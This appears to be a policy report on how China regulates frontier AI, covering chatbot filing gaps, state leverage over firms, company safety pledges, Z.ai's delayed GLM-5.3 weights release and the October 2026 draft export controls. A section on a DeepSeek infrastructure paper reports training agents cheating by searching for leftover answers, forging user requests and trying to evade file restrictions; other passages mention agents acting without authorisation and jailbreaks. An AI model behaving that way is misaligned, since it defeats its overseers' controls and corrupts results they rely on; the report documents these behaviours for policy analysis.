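The biggest gap is in Article 2 of the 2023 measures, which exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could train the most capable model in the world and use it internally to design a successor without filing anything under these measures. TC260's latest framework warns about this kind of self-accelerating development, but the filing system wouldn't detect it.

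A service offered only to foreigners is exempt too. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch abroad first while they wait for approval at home. The rules are aimed at services for the public, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials interpret this broadly and may apply the rules to some products meant only for business customers.

Rules on ethics review, in force since March 2026, narrow the gap for research. They apply to companies as well as universities and hospitals, according to Han Kun. Ethics committees review projects first, and outside experts must also review three kinds of high-risk work: systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect emotions or health, models that can steer public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems for safety-critical settings.

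The third category could cover an AI agent that controls part of a power grid, but it less clearly covers a general model with strong hacking skills and no particular use yet. The first review also depends on the committee's independence, and an institution's own committee might be reluctant to stop its most important project. Still, these rules can affect a project before there is a product, which the filing system can't do.

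### Do published weights need approval?

The 2023 measures probably don't cover a company that only publishes a model's weights. They regulate services and don't mention published weights. They define a provider as someone who uses generative AI to offer a service, including through a programming interface. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers clearly fits that definition, but one that uploads weights for others to download doesn't obviously fit it, especially if it uses a foreign website.

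The deep synthesis rules also require filing from companies that supply technology to a service, and a regulator who wanted to stop a release could argue that publishing weights counts as supplying it. The argument would be stronger if the developer helped Chinese customers install the model than if it only posted the files.

The filing system does affect how the weights are used afterwards. If a Chinese company downloads them and builds a public chatbot, that chatbot needs approval. In its 2024 document, TC260 also told companies building services on another developer's model to choose a filed one. The 2025 standard omits that instruction, but only apps that use filed models can take the easier registration route. A developer that wants Chinese businesses to adopt its model therefore has a reason to file it, even if it gives the weights away.

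The main safety weakness is that a developer could publish a model's weights before applying for approval of its Chinese chatbot. A refusal would then stop only the chatbot. The export controls that Beijing drafted in October 2026 could change this for some models by requiring a decision before the weights leave the country.

### Party committees and special shares

Companies file a model only when they plan to offer it to the public, so an official who wanted to stop a training run would have no filing to refuse. The official would have to use the state's other means of influencing the company. Most of these weren't designed for AI safety, and the public evidence for them varies widely.

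The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any company with at least three Party members, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for it to operate. In a state-owned company such as China Mobile, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board makes them. In a private company, the Party organisation has no general right to overrule the managers. It can explain Party policy, urge the company to obey the law and tell officials what the company is doing.

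The legal position is well documented, but there is little public evidence of what Party committees do inside AI laboratories. A committee of junior staff may do little more than hold study meetings, while one that includes senior managers could pass on an instruction that the company takes very seriously. So having a committee is weak evidence that the Party controls a company's research.

Special management shares, often called golden shares, give the state a more formal role. A state investor buys about 1 per cent of a company, usually a subsidiary that handles online content, and receives rights that such a small holding wouldn't normally carry. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance has said it needed the arrangement for its media licences in China. A fund linked to the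 CAC later took a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary.

Company registries list the shares and the directors, so the existence of these stakes is well documented. Any vetoes depend on company articles and shareholder agreements, which outsiders can't always see. A director at a media subsidiary could object to its content policy but may have no say over a laboratory elsewhere in the group. The stakes seem designed to control news and video, and there is no good public evidence that officials have used one to stop AI training.

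The government-backed fund's stake in DeepSeek is more directly tied to the models, but Liang holds a majority and can outvote the fund on ordinary decisions. The fund could block a decision only if the shareholder agreement gave it a veto.

### Money, chips and customers

State investors can attach conditions to their money or decline to invest again. This probably has the most effect on a young company that is spending heavily and has few other backers. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both raised money from private companies too, so a threat from one state fund is less serious. The investments are fairly easy to find in company records, but the conditions usually aren't.

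The state could gain more influence over training through the computing power it supplies and subsidises. State-owned telecom operators run large data centres, and many local governments subsidise the computing that AI companies buy. Officials could withdraw a company's subsidy or tell the operators to stop serving it. Because chips are scarce, the company might struggle to find computing elsewhere. The subsidies are often public, but there is little reliable information about how much state-controlled computing each developer uses. A company with its own chips would be harder to stop this way, though it would still need electricity and, eventually, new hardware.

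Government customers such as ministries and state banks can influence AI products by requiring security tests in their contracts, refusing a product or cancelling an order. Public tenders provide evidence of some of these contracts, but sensitive ones may never be published. Losing state customers would hurt a company that depends on them much more than one with mostly private or foreign customers. Refusing to buy a dangerous model also does not necessarily stop its developer from training it.

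### Share listings and staff travel

The power over share listings is better documented. Since March 2023, Chinese companies that want to list overseas, including in Hong Kong, have had to file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission, the stock market regulator, which can stop a listing that would endanger national security. Online platforms that hold personal data on more than a million users must also undergo a separate cybersecurity review if they want to list in a foreign country. Companies that list in Shanghai also need the commission's approval.

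Officials could therefore delay the share sales that Moonshot and DeepSeek are planning, so both companies have a strong reason to avoid a dispute with Beijing before they list. Officials will have less influence after the listings, because the companies will have their money, though they will still need regulators' cooperation for some later fundraising. A delay wouldn't legally require either company to stop training a model, but it would make refusing an official's request more expensive.

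The Chinese state can restrict travel by the people who build AI models. China's exit and entry law lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they consider the departure a threat to national security or interests. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had been asked to hand in their passports.

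The state's legal power to restrict travel is clear, but reports of restrictions on AI researchers rely largely on unnamed sources, so it's hard to know how many people they affect. Such restrictions would help Beijing keep expertise in China and make it harder for a founder to move a laboratory abroad after a dispute. They could also hinder safety cooperation, because researchers who can't travel have fewer chances to compare dangerous results with foreign colleagues.

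## How firms read signals that are not law

Chinese AI companies often try to work out what the leadership wants and change course before officials use any of these powers. Guessing correctly keeps a company on good terms with its regulator and lowers the risk of spending a year on a product it can't launch. Most of what officials have written about severe AI risks has no legal force, so its effect depends largely on how companies read it.

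### How a priority reaches a company

A priority usually begins with a leader's speech or a national plan, and ministries then make it more specific. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, found that the year's most notable developments were in national guidance and voluntary standards, which do not bind companies the way regulations do. According to OhmyNews, a framework from the standards committee TC260 usually leads to national standards, then to industry rules, and finally to company procedures. A compliance officer can therefore treat a new framework as a preview of later obligations.

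Scholars and state media help companies interpret the leaders' general remarks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University discussed Xi's July 2026 speech on AI alongside a British report of 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on American models. Dong asked for evidence of safety, which Xi had not done.

Firms can react much faster to hostile commentary. In August 2021 a state-run newspaper called online games "spiritual opium", and Tencent announced tighter limits on children's play the same day. The government imposed its own limit at the end of the month.

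Officials also meet company founders. In January 2025, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek attended a meeting where Premier Li Qiang asked for comments on the government's annual work report. In February he attended another, where Xi encouraged private entrepreneurs. Other companies could reasonably conclude that Beijing approved of DeepSeek's business, including its practice of publishing model weights. Private instructions, such as advice on which chips to buy, are harder for outsiders to document.

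An investigation can also change behaviour without a new rule. In December 2025 eight platform companies, including JD.com, Meituan and Douyin, signed a pledge with Beijing's consumer association on the responsible use of AI. MLex's *Chinese platforms sign first responsible-AI pledge after probe flags oversight gaps* (2025) reports that a three-month investigation had just found undisclosed AI-generated hosts, misleading marketing and weak oversight. The companies knew which practices officials disliked, and signing was better for them than waiting to be penalised.

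### From Xi's speech to a new department at ByteDance

AI agent safety became a priority in this way during 2026. The joint opinions on agents came out in May, and Xi gave his speech about human control on 17 July. By 28 July the national standards administration had formally ordered a mandatory standard on basic safety requirements for agents, according to the industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026). Another issue of the bulletin records a self-discipline pact, also released in July, on how agents handle personal information. TC260's third framework followed in September.

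In October ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, announced a separate department for model safety and alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions and safety limits). The department's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to the head of Seed. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, the department will work on keeping AI agents from exceeding what users have authorised, and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

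The order of events doesn't prove that Xi's speech caused any of this. Officials ordered the agent standard within two weeks of the speech, so preparation must have started earlier, and Xi was probably endorsing work already under way. Seed also had commercial reasons. It said in a recruitment post that safety and alignment would determine whether companies could deploy models on a large scale. American models had also broken out of tests and attacked real companies that summer, which would worry any developer of agents. The political signal and ByteDance's business interests favoured the same decision, which makes compliance much more likely.

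The change is still significant, because Chinese developers have mostly left safety and alignment to their general compliance teams. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Seed is the first frontier laboratory in China to set up a separate department for safety and alignment. ByteDance had created a department for AI data and safety in August, but TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes that department's work as mostly collecting, generating and cleaning training data.

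The new department plans to automate testing for weaknesses, build test environments for agents and develop tools to monitor and explain what models do. It also wants independent testing. IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI* reports that Seed will start by hiring ten researchers, who will work in Beijing, Shanghai or San Jose, California. Existing safety staff will join them, but ten is a small number for a company of ByteDance's size. The head of Seed is also responsible for making its models more capable, so he would have to weigh a warning from the new department against his own release plans.

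### Companies help to write the rules

Companies also help write the documents they later have to interpret. TC260's draft guide to the safe use of AI applications, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), lists 22 organisations that helped draft it. Six are technology companies: Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group, Kuaishou (a video platform) and Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business). Two are state-owned banks, and most of the others are government centres and research institutes.

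The industry ministry, MIIT, has a similar arrangement, a 41-member committee formed in December 2024 to write industry standards for AI, including its testing and risks. MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024) lists representatives of Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba, SenseTime and the three big telecom operators.

Regulators have good reason to want this help, because engineers know which requirements a developer can meet, as the dispute over the 2023 draft rules on generative AI showed. However, a company can use the same access to weaken a requirement that is feasible but expensive.

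It's hard for outsiders to tell whether companies lobbied for a change to a standard or the drafters made it for their own reasons. For example, TC260's warning about deceptive and self-copying AI disappeared from the 2025 chatbot standard, but the published lists of drafters don't record who argued for what.

Officials also published the October 2026 export controls as a proposal, which gave companies a chance to respond. A commerce ministry spokesperson then suggested that developers releasing open-source models could report a release and export at once. Colville, now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, takes this as a sign that the ministry wants to monitor releases more than obstruct them. The remark has no legal force, but companies will probably base their plans on it.

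### The MIIT-backed benchmark

In July 2026 MIIT's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre began work on a safety benchmark, a common set of tests for AI models. On a Monday it published a notice inviting companies and experts to help, with applications due on Tuesday. The short deadline favours companies that already work with the centre. The centre also helped draft TC260's guide.

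The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The centre plans to combine automated stress tests with human checks. It will measure how often models invent facts or leak data, and whether users can get around their safeguards with "jailbreak" prompts.

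Chen also reports that the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The standard companies use to get public chatbots approved has the same numbers, so the centre probably took its list from there. If so, the benchmark will have the same gap on hacking and biological weapons. Testing for jailbreaks is still useful, because a safeguard that a jailbreak can bypass gives little protection against any kind of misuse.

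Developers involved in the work can point out tests that don't work, but those who help write the questions can also train their models to answer them. The centre could reduce this problem by keeping some questions secret from its partners.

Another MIIT institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), already runs safety assessments. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies can register for the 2026 round. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can choose not to register.

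### What companies have promised

Three documents contain most of what Chinese developers have promised or proposed on severe risks.

| Document | Chinese participants | Main content | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Zhipu, now Z.ai | Set risk thresholds; in extreme cases, don't develop or release the model | A framework for open-weight models, November 2026 |
| AI Industry Alliance pledge, December 2024 | 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent | Safety teams, model testing, data protection, transparency and research | Companies' accounts of their progress, July 2025 |
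| Frontier risk framework, July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Concordia AI | Warning levels and red lines for severe risks | Test reports in July 2025 and February 2026; a second version in July 2026 |

Sixteen companies signed AI safety commitments at the Seoul summit, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, but it doesn't assume that those that did not sign lacked interest.

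The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to identify the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and they promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

Many more Chinese companies signed the pledge that CAICT announced that December through the AI Industry Alliance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that it closely follows the Seoul commitments. But *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), a summary of the pledge by the American AI policy database AGORA, lists no threshold and no commitment to stop. A company could set up a safety team, test its model thoroughly, find something alarming and still release the model without breaking any of the listed promises.

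In July 2025, DeepSeek and other large signatories described how they had carried out the pledge. Their reporting back suggests that they took it somewhat seriously, but they were assessing themselves. The reports also don't fully dispel Colville's suspicion that signatories understood *anquan* mainly as political security, because a safety team can spend most of its time on banned content.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute, so its framework doesn't commit Alibaba or DeepSeek to anything. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, in areas including cyberattacks, biological threats, mass manipulation and loss of control. The laboratory has also published tests based on the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) concluded that none of the models tested had crossed a red line, and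 the February 2026 edition added 17 harder scenarios to the tests of autonomous cyberattack. The laboratory's testing is more detailed than anything in the government's approval tests, but the laboratory has no power to delay another developer's model.

### Z.ai's framework and the GLM-5.3 delay

Z.ai missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. By December 2025 twelve companies, none of them Chinese, had published one, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Z.ai and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) in November 2026. It cites advice from TC260, a standards committee, that open-source developers should agree on shared rules and prohibited uses.

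The framework covers risks that increase when a developer publishes a model's weights. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should judge such a model by what a skilled attacker could make it do after removing its safeguards, and should therefore try this attack itself before release. An ability that might be acceptable in a model kept on the company's own servers could be too dangerous in one whose weights are public.

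The framework recommends sorting models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, but should release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of a red one. The developer chooses the zone by weighing the model's abilities, who might misuse it and where they might run it against society's capacity to cope with the harm. The framework calls for an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones. It also doesn't name anyone at Z.ai who could refuse a release.

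Z.ai had already tried a staged release that August. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights, saying the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. Approved security companies tested it first. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). By Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for its predecessor.

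Z.ai did this although no Chinese law required it, which is the best evidence so far that a Chinese company will make some sacrifice to reduce a frontier risk. But the sacrifice was small, and two weeks is much less than companies usually need to fix a high-risk flaw, so many defenders would still have been exposed when the weights came out. Anthropic, a competitor, later reported that fairly simple techniques could get around the model's safeguards (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

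### How disclosure compares with American companies

The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers on their safety practices. In July 2025 it gave Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and DeepSeek an F, while Anthropic got the best grade, a C+. In December it put Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba in the D range, along with the American companies xAI and Meta. On these grades, the leading American developers are clearly ahead of the Chinese ones, but the weaker American developers aren't.

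The institute cautioned that its criteria reward public disclosure and self-governance, which are less common in China, where companies answer more to regulators. This caveat is fair for chatbots, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) receives security assessments that the public never sees. It is weaker for severe risks, which those assessments mostly leave out, so a developer that publishes nothing about its model's hacking ability may not have told the regulator about it either.

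### Untrustworthy agents at DeepSeek

DeepSeek has been frank about misbehaving agents in a paper on computing infrastructure. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that runs the sandboxes where the company's models practise tasks during training. One unit of the system handles about three million sandboxes a day. The paper, which lists Liang Wenfeng as an author, states that "agent execution is untrustworthy".

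They mean that agents damage the systems they run on and cheat at their tasks. Some searched the platform's files and logs for leftover answers, or tried to forge requests from users. After DeepSeek restricted access to files and internal communications, one agent's attempt to get around the restrictions forced a file system to shut down. Other failures were accidents, such as when an agent crashed the machine by running an ordinary command.

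DeepSeek's engineers responded by limiting which files, connections and websites an agent could reach. They concede that these limits address only part of the problem. The paper's performance tests don't cover the limits, so readers can't tell how often the limits work.

These observations are valuable because they come from a Chinese developer's own daily operations. But Huang and colleagues were trying to protect their training results and machines. Their paper doesn't assess the safety of a DeepSeek model or show whether a published model could help someone attack a bank. A company can have strong commercial reasons to control agents inside its own data centre but much weaker ones to withhold a model's weights.

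### Grow fast and stay safe

Officials often promote growth and safety in the same speech. On 31 July 2026 Jiang Yi, spokesman for the economic planning commission, praised Chinese companies for releasing huge open-source models and noted that Chinese models had passed ten billion downloads worldwide. He also promised faster work on an AI law and a "dynamic balance" between development and safety. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) calls for a "safety core" inside the "flywheel" of development. A company whose product is profitable and possibly dangerous gets little guidance from such statements.

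Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, find that since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, China has put more emphasis on AI as a source of growth and has also talked more concretely about catastrophic risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that one of the country's top seven officials warned at Davos that same month against unrestrained competition in AI. Competition among Chinese developers has intensified since then.

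Companies therefore have to guess which message officials will enforce, and the best evidence is what officials have punished before. Suppose a developer discovers a week before release that its new model is unusually good at hacking. Xi supports open-source AI, competitors are about to publish their own models, and investors are waiting for a share sale. The reasons to delay are a voluntary framework and general remarks about human control. No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have punished a company for publishing a model with dangerous abilities, so the developer will probably release it, perhaps after a short delay like Z.ai's.

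The same developer would treat a chatbot that criticised the Party very differently, because the CAC can refuse to approve it. Vague rules about content tend to make companies cautious, since they know that a penalty is likely but not exactly what is forbidden. Vague warnings about catastrophic risk don't carry that threat, but they may still influence a company that needs officials' approval for a stock market listing, or one whose managers are worried about the risk.

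Vague signals let officials become stricter without changing a rule. If a company misreads them, a regulator can suspend its chatbot but cannot recall model weights that are already public.

DeepSeek had to make such a guess in October 2026. Four days after the commerce ministry proposed its export controls, the company published DeepInfer, software that makes AI models run faster. Colville thinks the software might need a licence under the proposed rules, though he finds them too vague to be sure. DeepSeek apparently decided that the draft didn't cover DeepInfer, or that officials wouldn't object.

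## The October 2026 draft export controls on advanced AI

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, the draft that DeepSeek had to interpret, on 16 October 2026. It would add 23 AI technologies to a list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Unlike the approval rules for chatbots, it would treat models differently depending on their size or ability. But it would apply only when technology leaves China, so a company could train even the most capable model in China and sell it there without an export licence.

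### The draft list and the duty already in force

MOFCOM has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001 and has revised it several times, most recently in 2025, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*. CSET, which translated the 2025 edition, explains that one part of the catalogue lists technologies that companies may never export, and a much longer part lists those whose export is restricted. In practice, exporters need a licence for the restricted technologies. Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. It added battery manufacturing in 2025.

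The AI entries are part of a package of 40 technologies, which also includes 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a licence to export another 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

These bans and licences were still proposals when the comment period closed on 15 November. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a briefing published by the law firm Akin on 20 November, describes a draft whose scope is unsettled. But the briefing refers to the deadline as still to come, so it is weak evidence of what the ministries did with the comments.

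Companies already have to register with MOFCOM before exporting anything on the proposed list. The requirement began on 16 October, covers exports that had already begun, and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists three situations that require registration: transferring ownership of the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign entity become its owner or controller. MOFCOM can add other situations by notice. ChinaTalk (2026) links the rule on foreign control to Meta's purchase of the AI agent company Manus, which Beijing forced the companies to reverse.

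The exporter decides whether its technology is on the list. If it is, the exporter tells MOFCOM the recipient, destination country, intended use and approximate price. ChinaTalk reports that the form also covers exports made without a contract, which may be a way to capture open-source releases. The National Law Review (2026) describes registration as a filing, not an approval. Officials therefore learn of an export in advance, but would need some other legal power to stop it.

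ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a temporary duty like this, and suggests that Beijing is collecting information about exports before it decides what to license. That is plausible, because MOFCOM has much more experience with minerals and factory equipment than with files that anyone can copy.

### Three tests for a restricted model

A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model if the model met any of three tests. Core technology includes the weights, the source code, the architecture and important checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It also includes methods for training the model more efficiently or running the finished model faster.

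| Test | Threshold | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | At least 10^26 FLOP | None released by 20 October 2026, on current estimates |
| Size | At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 models |
| Ranking | Global top ten in certain public evaluations at the time of export | Potentially many, depending on the rankings officials use |

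The computation threshold also appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in California's law on frontier models, SB 53. Under those American rules, it determined which developers had to report on their work or meet safety duties at home. MOFCOM would use it to decide what may leave the country, so this rule would not require developers to tell anyone if they passed the threshold inside China.

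On its own, the computation test would currently have very little effect. ChinaTalk cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The size test counts parameters, which are roughly a model's weights, and it covers some existing Chinese models, such as K3. By October, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi had not released a model above 2 trillion parameters, though each had one near or above 1 trillion.

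More models will probably pass the size test soon. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that in September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A developer could avoid this test by limiting a model to 1.9 trillion parameters, perhaps with little loss of performance, but a very good model that size might still meet the ranking test.

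The ranking test is the hardest to predict. According to ChinaTalk, officials could use public evaluations by leading testing organisations and large industry platforms. The rankings could measure overall performance, specialist skills, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else. The draft doesn't name a ranking, and the existing ones often disagree. A model could also need a licence one month but not the next, because a competitor had pushed it out of the top ten.

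A cheap model could meet the ranking test just by being popular. Colville notes that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The draft could also restrict a model because it ranked among the ten safest in the world. This would make sense as a way to protect a valuable Chinese product, but little sense as a way to keep dangerous AI from spreading.

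### A large model with a small training run

Suppose a Chinese developer builds a model with 2 trillion parameters but designs it so that only 50 billion are active at a time. It trains the model on 40 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). At about six operations per active parameter per token, the total is:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 12 per cent of the computation threshold. To reach 10^26 FLOP with the same model, the developer would need about 333 trillion tokens. The other 1.95 trillion parameters don't appear in the calculation, but they count towards the size test, so the developer would need a licence to export the model.

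This design is common in China because it lets a company with few chips build a large model. One of Alibaba's models above the size threshold is Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active ones. If Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, the training would have taken about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch's figure for the largest Chinese runs.

The drafters probably added the size test because they knew that computation alone would miss China's best models. Size appeals to regulators mainly because it is easy to check, but neither size nor computation measures what a model can do. A smaller, better-trained model may be more dangerous than one with 2 trillion parameters.

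### Control through training data

The draft would ban exports of large models that companies train on "core data" and then use to provide services. Colville explains that core data is data whose leak could seriously threaten political security, the economy or public order. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would also need a licence, even if they met none of the three tests.

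The Straits Times implies that a model would have to meet both the data and size conditions to be controlled, but Akin treats them as separate grounds for control. Jincheng Tongda & Neal also notes that an exception for important data would not exempt a model from the other tests.

One such exception applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data. The developer must also take security measures and prevent the model from reproducing the important data, which must not have substantially improved research on core technologies in its field. If officials measured the share in tokens, a company training on 40 trillion tokens could include up to 40 billion tokens of important data. Another exception covers data that is already legally public.

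These entries protect Chinese secrets that a model may have memorised, such as detailed information about infrastructure. A foreign buyer could try to extract these secrets from the weights without receiving the original files. Even a fairly weak model could pose this danger, because it comes from what the model has memorised.

### Bans on attack tools and agents for critical systems

The proposed ban on certain AI attack technologies is the part of the draft most clearly about severe misuse. It covers AI that creates malicious code, changes it to avoid detection and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. According to Colville, the criteria include high success rates at escaping sandboxes and at self-replicating.

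TC260's voluntary safety framework warns about some of the same abilities. The draft is the first text discussed so far that would attach a legal consequence to them, but only for exports. A Chinese company could still develop such a system and a Chinese agency could still use it, so the ban wouldn't protect anyone from an attack launched inside China.

The draft is more lenient on tools that use AI to find security flaws. It would require a licence for those that meet certain benchmarks, but wouldn't ban them. That makes sense because defenders need these tools too, but officials would have to decide which entry applies to a tool that can also write attacks.

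The draft would also ban exports of powerful AI agents designed specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. An agent built for the control room of China's power grid could reveal how the grid works and which commands its systems accept. For other agents, the need for a licence would depend on how well they plan, use tools and work with other agents, and not simply on whether the company calls its product an agent.

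Other entries have little to do with runaway AI. The draft would ban the export of accurate systems for detecting deepfakes in data that crosses China's borders, probably because an adversary with the detector could learn to make fakes that evade it. Translation software for Chinese minority languages would need a licence if it performed well enough. The biomedicine entries include a more familiar kind of safety measure, a ban on exporting some methods for making pathogens more dangerous.

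### Online access, published weights and automatic licences

Most foreign users of Chinese AI would notice no change, because the draft controls the transfer of technology, not access to a service. In a statement reprinted by ITHome, MOFCOM says the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A person in Brazil who uses a Chinese chatbot receives answers but not the model itself.

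| What the company does with a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface | No export licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No export licence, though MOFCOM hasn't defined "lightweight" |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available if the risks are controllable |
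| Gives a foreign customer the weights to run independently | Ordinary export licence |
| Transfers weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

Under the last row, Moonshot wouldn't need a licence for K3, because it published the weights in July. It would need one for a successor. The National Law Review warns that a first release doesn't count as "already public", so the developer would have to use the automatic licence, if it was eligible.

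The draft could affect Moonshot's plans to have American companies host its models. If Moonshot gave Amazon the unpublished weights of a large new model, it would probably need an ordinary licence, even if Amazon's customers could only query the model. Moonshot could apparently avoid this by first publishing the weights under an automatic licence, since Amazon could then download them like anyone else. The draft might therefore encourage companies to publish models they would otherwise have licensed privately.

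Nobody outside the ministries knows how automatic the licences will be. Colville notes that the Foreign Trade Law provides for automatic licences to monitor trade in goods, but that there is no established procedure for technology. An automatic licence to import goods usually takes ten working days. A similar wait for AI would be about as long as Z.ai's voluntary delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

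Officials could use those ten days to test a model's ability to hack, but MOFCOM hasn't proposed this. According to etnet, the main information required on the temporary registration form is about the companies, the destination, and the technology, its use and its value. Officials couldn't tell from this information whether the model could hack into a power company.

An ordinary licence takes more work, because the exporter must obtain a letter of intent before serious negotiations begin and then apply for the licence itself. Officials can use this procedure to cause delays. According to Colville, MOFCOM severely disrupted the world's supply of rare earths in 2025 by issuing ordinary licences slowly. For AI, the ministry promises a convenient process in several other cases, including chip manufacturing abroad and joint research that uses foreign resources.

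### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

The first reported cases of compliance came within a week. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing their technology and authorising its use abroad. The headline of a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), described this as approval, which may be too strong because registration is only a filing and the automatic licences don't exist yet.

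The announcement also doesn't identify the models, the destination countries or any individual authorisation, according to Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026). Neither company immediately replied to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*. So the only evidence that the companies registered comes from an outlet with an interest in showing that the new system works.

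The claim is still quite likely to be true. Registering is a small burden for a company, and both companies need good relations with officials. They may also have had time to prepare. Yuyuan Tantian said the government had been working on the revision since the first half of the year, and MOFCOM says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft. A second post the next day reported that foreign internet users were urging other Chinese developers to follow the two companies, so registering was also becoming good publicity.

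DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters in October, so if it registered a model, the most likely reason is the ranking test, though it may just have been cautious. It may also have been unsure whether the draft covered DeepInfer, which supports the popular V4.1-Flash, and registered it to be safe.

ChinaTalk says companies have an incentive to rush to release large models before the final catalogue is published, because technology that is already public will be exempt. The incentive is probably modest for developers that publish their weights, because an early release would spare them only the need for an automatic licence, and they would still have to consider the registration duty. It would be much stronger if they expected automatic licences to become slow or political.

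DeepInfer is the closest thing to a known example of a hurried release, but it's a poor one because DeepSeek could not have built it in the four days after the announcement. At most, DeepSeek could have published it earlier than planned. The state media's account of the two registrations suggests that business continued as usual, without delay. A better test will come when Moonshot or Alibaba is ready to publish another model with more than 2 trillion parameters.

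### Safety, know-how or bargaining power

MOFCOM says the AI controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry's warning that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical systems. The bans on attack technology and on dangerous work with pathogens fit this explanation well, because they target specific harmful abilities for which no automatic licence would be available.

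The draft applies a stricter procedure to sharing a large model with one foreign user than to publishing it, which fits badly with the view that its main aim is to prevent misuse. A company would need an ordinary licence to give a restricted model to a foreign hospital, whose identity and purpose officials could check, but could get an automatic licence to publish the same model for everyone, including criminals. A defender of the draft could reply that Xi supports open-source AI and that MOFCOM has to work within his policy, but this means accepting that safety comes second when it conflicts with that policy.

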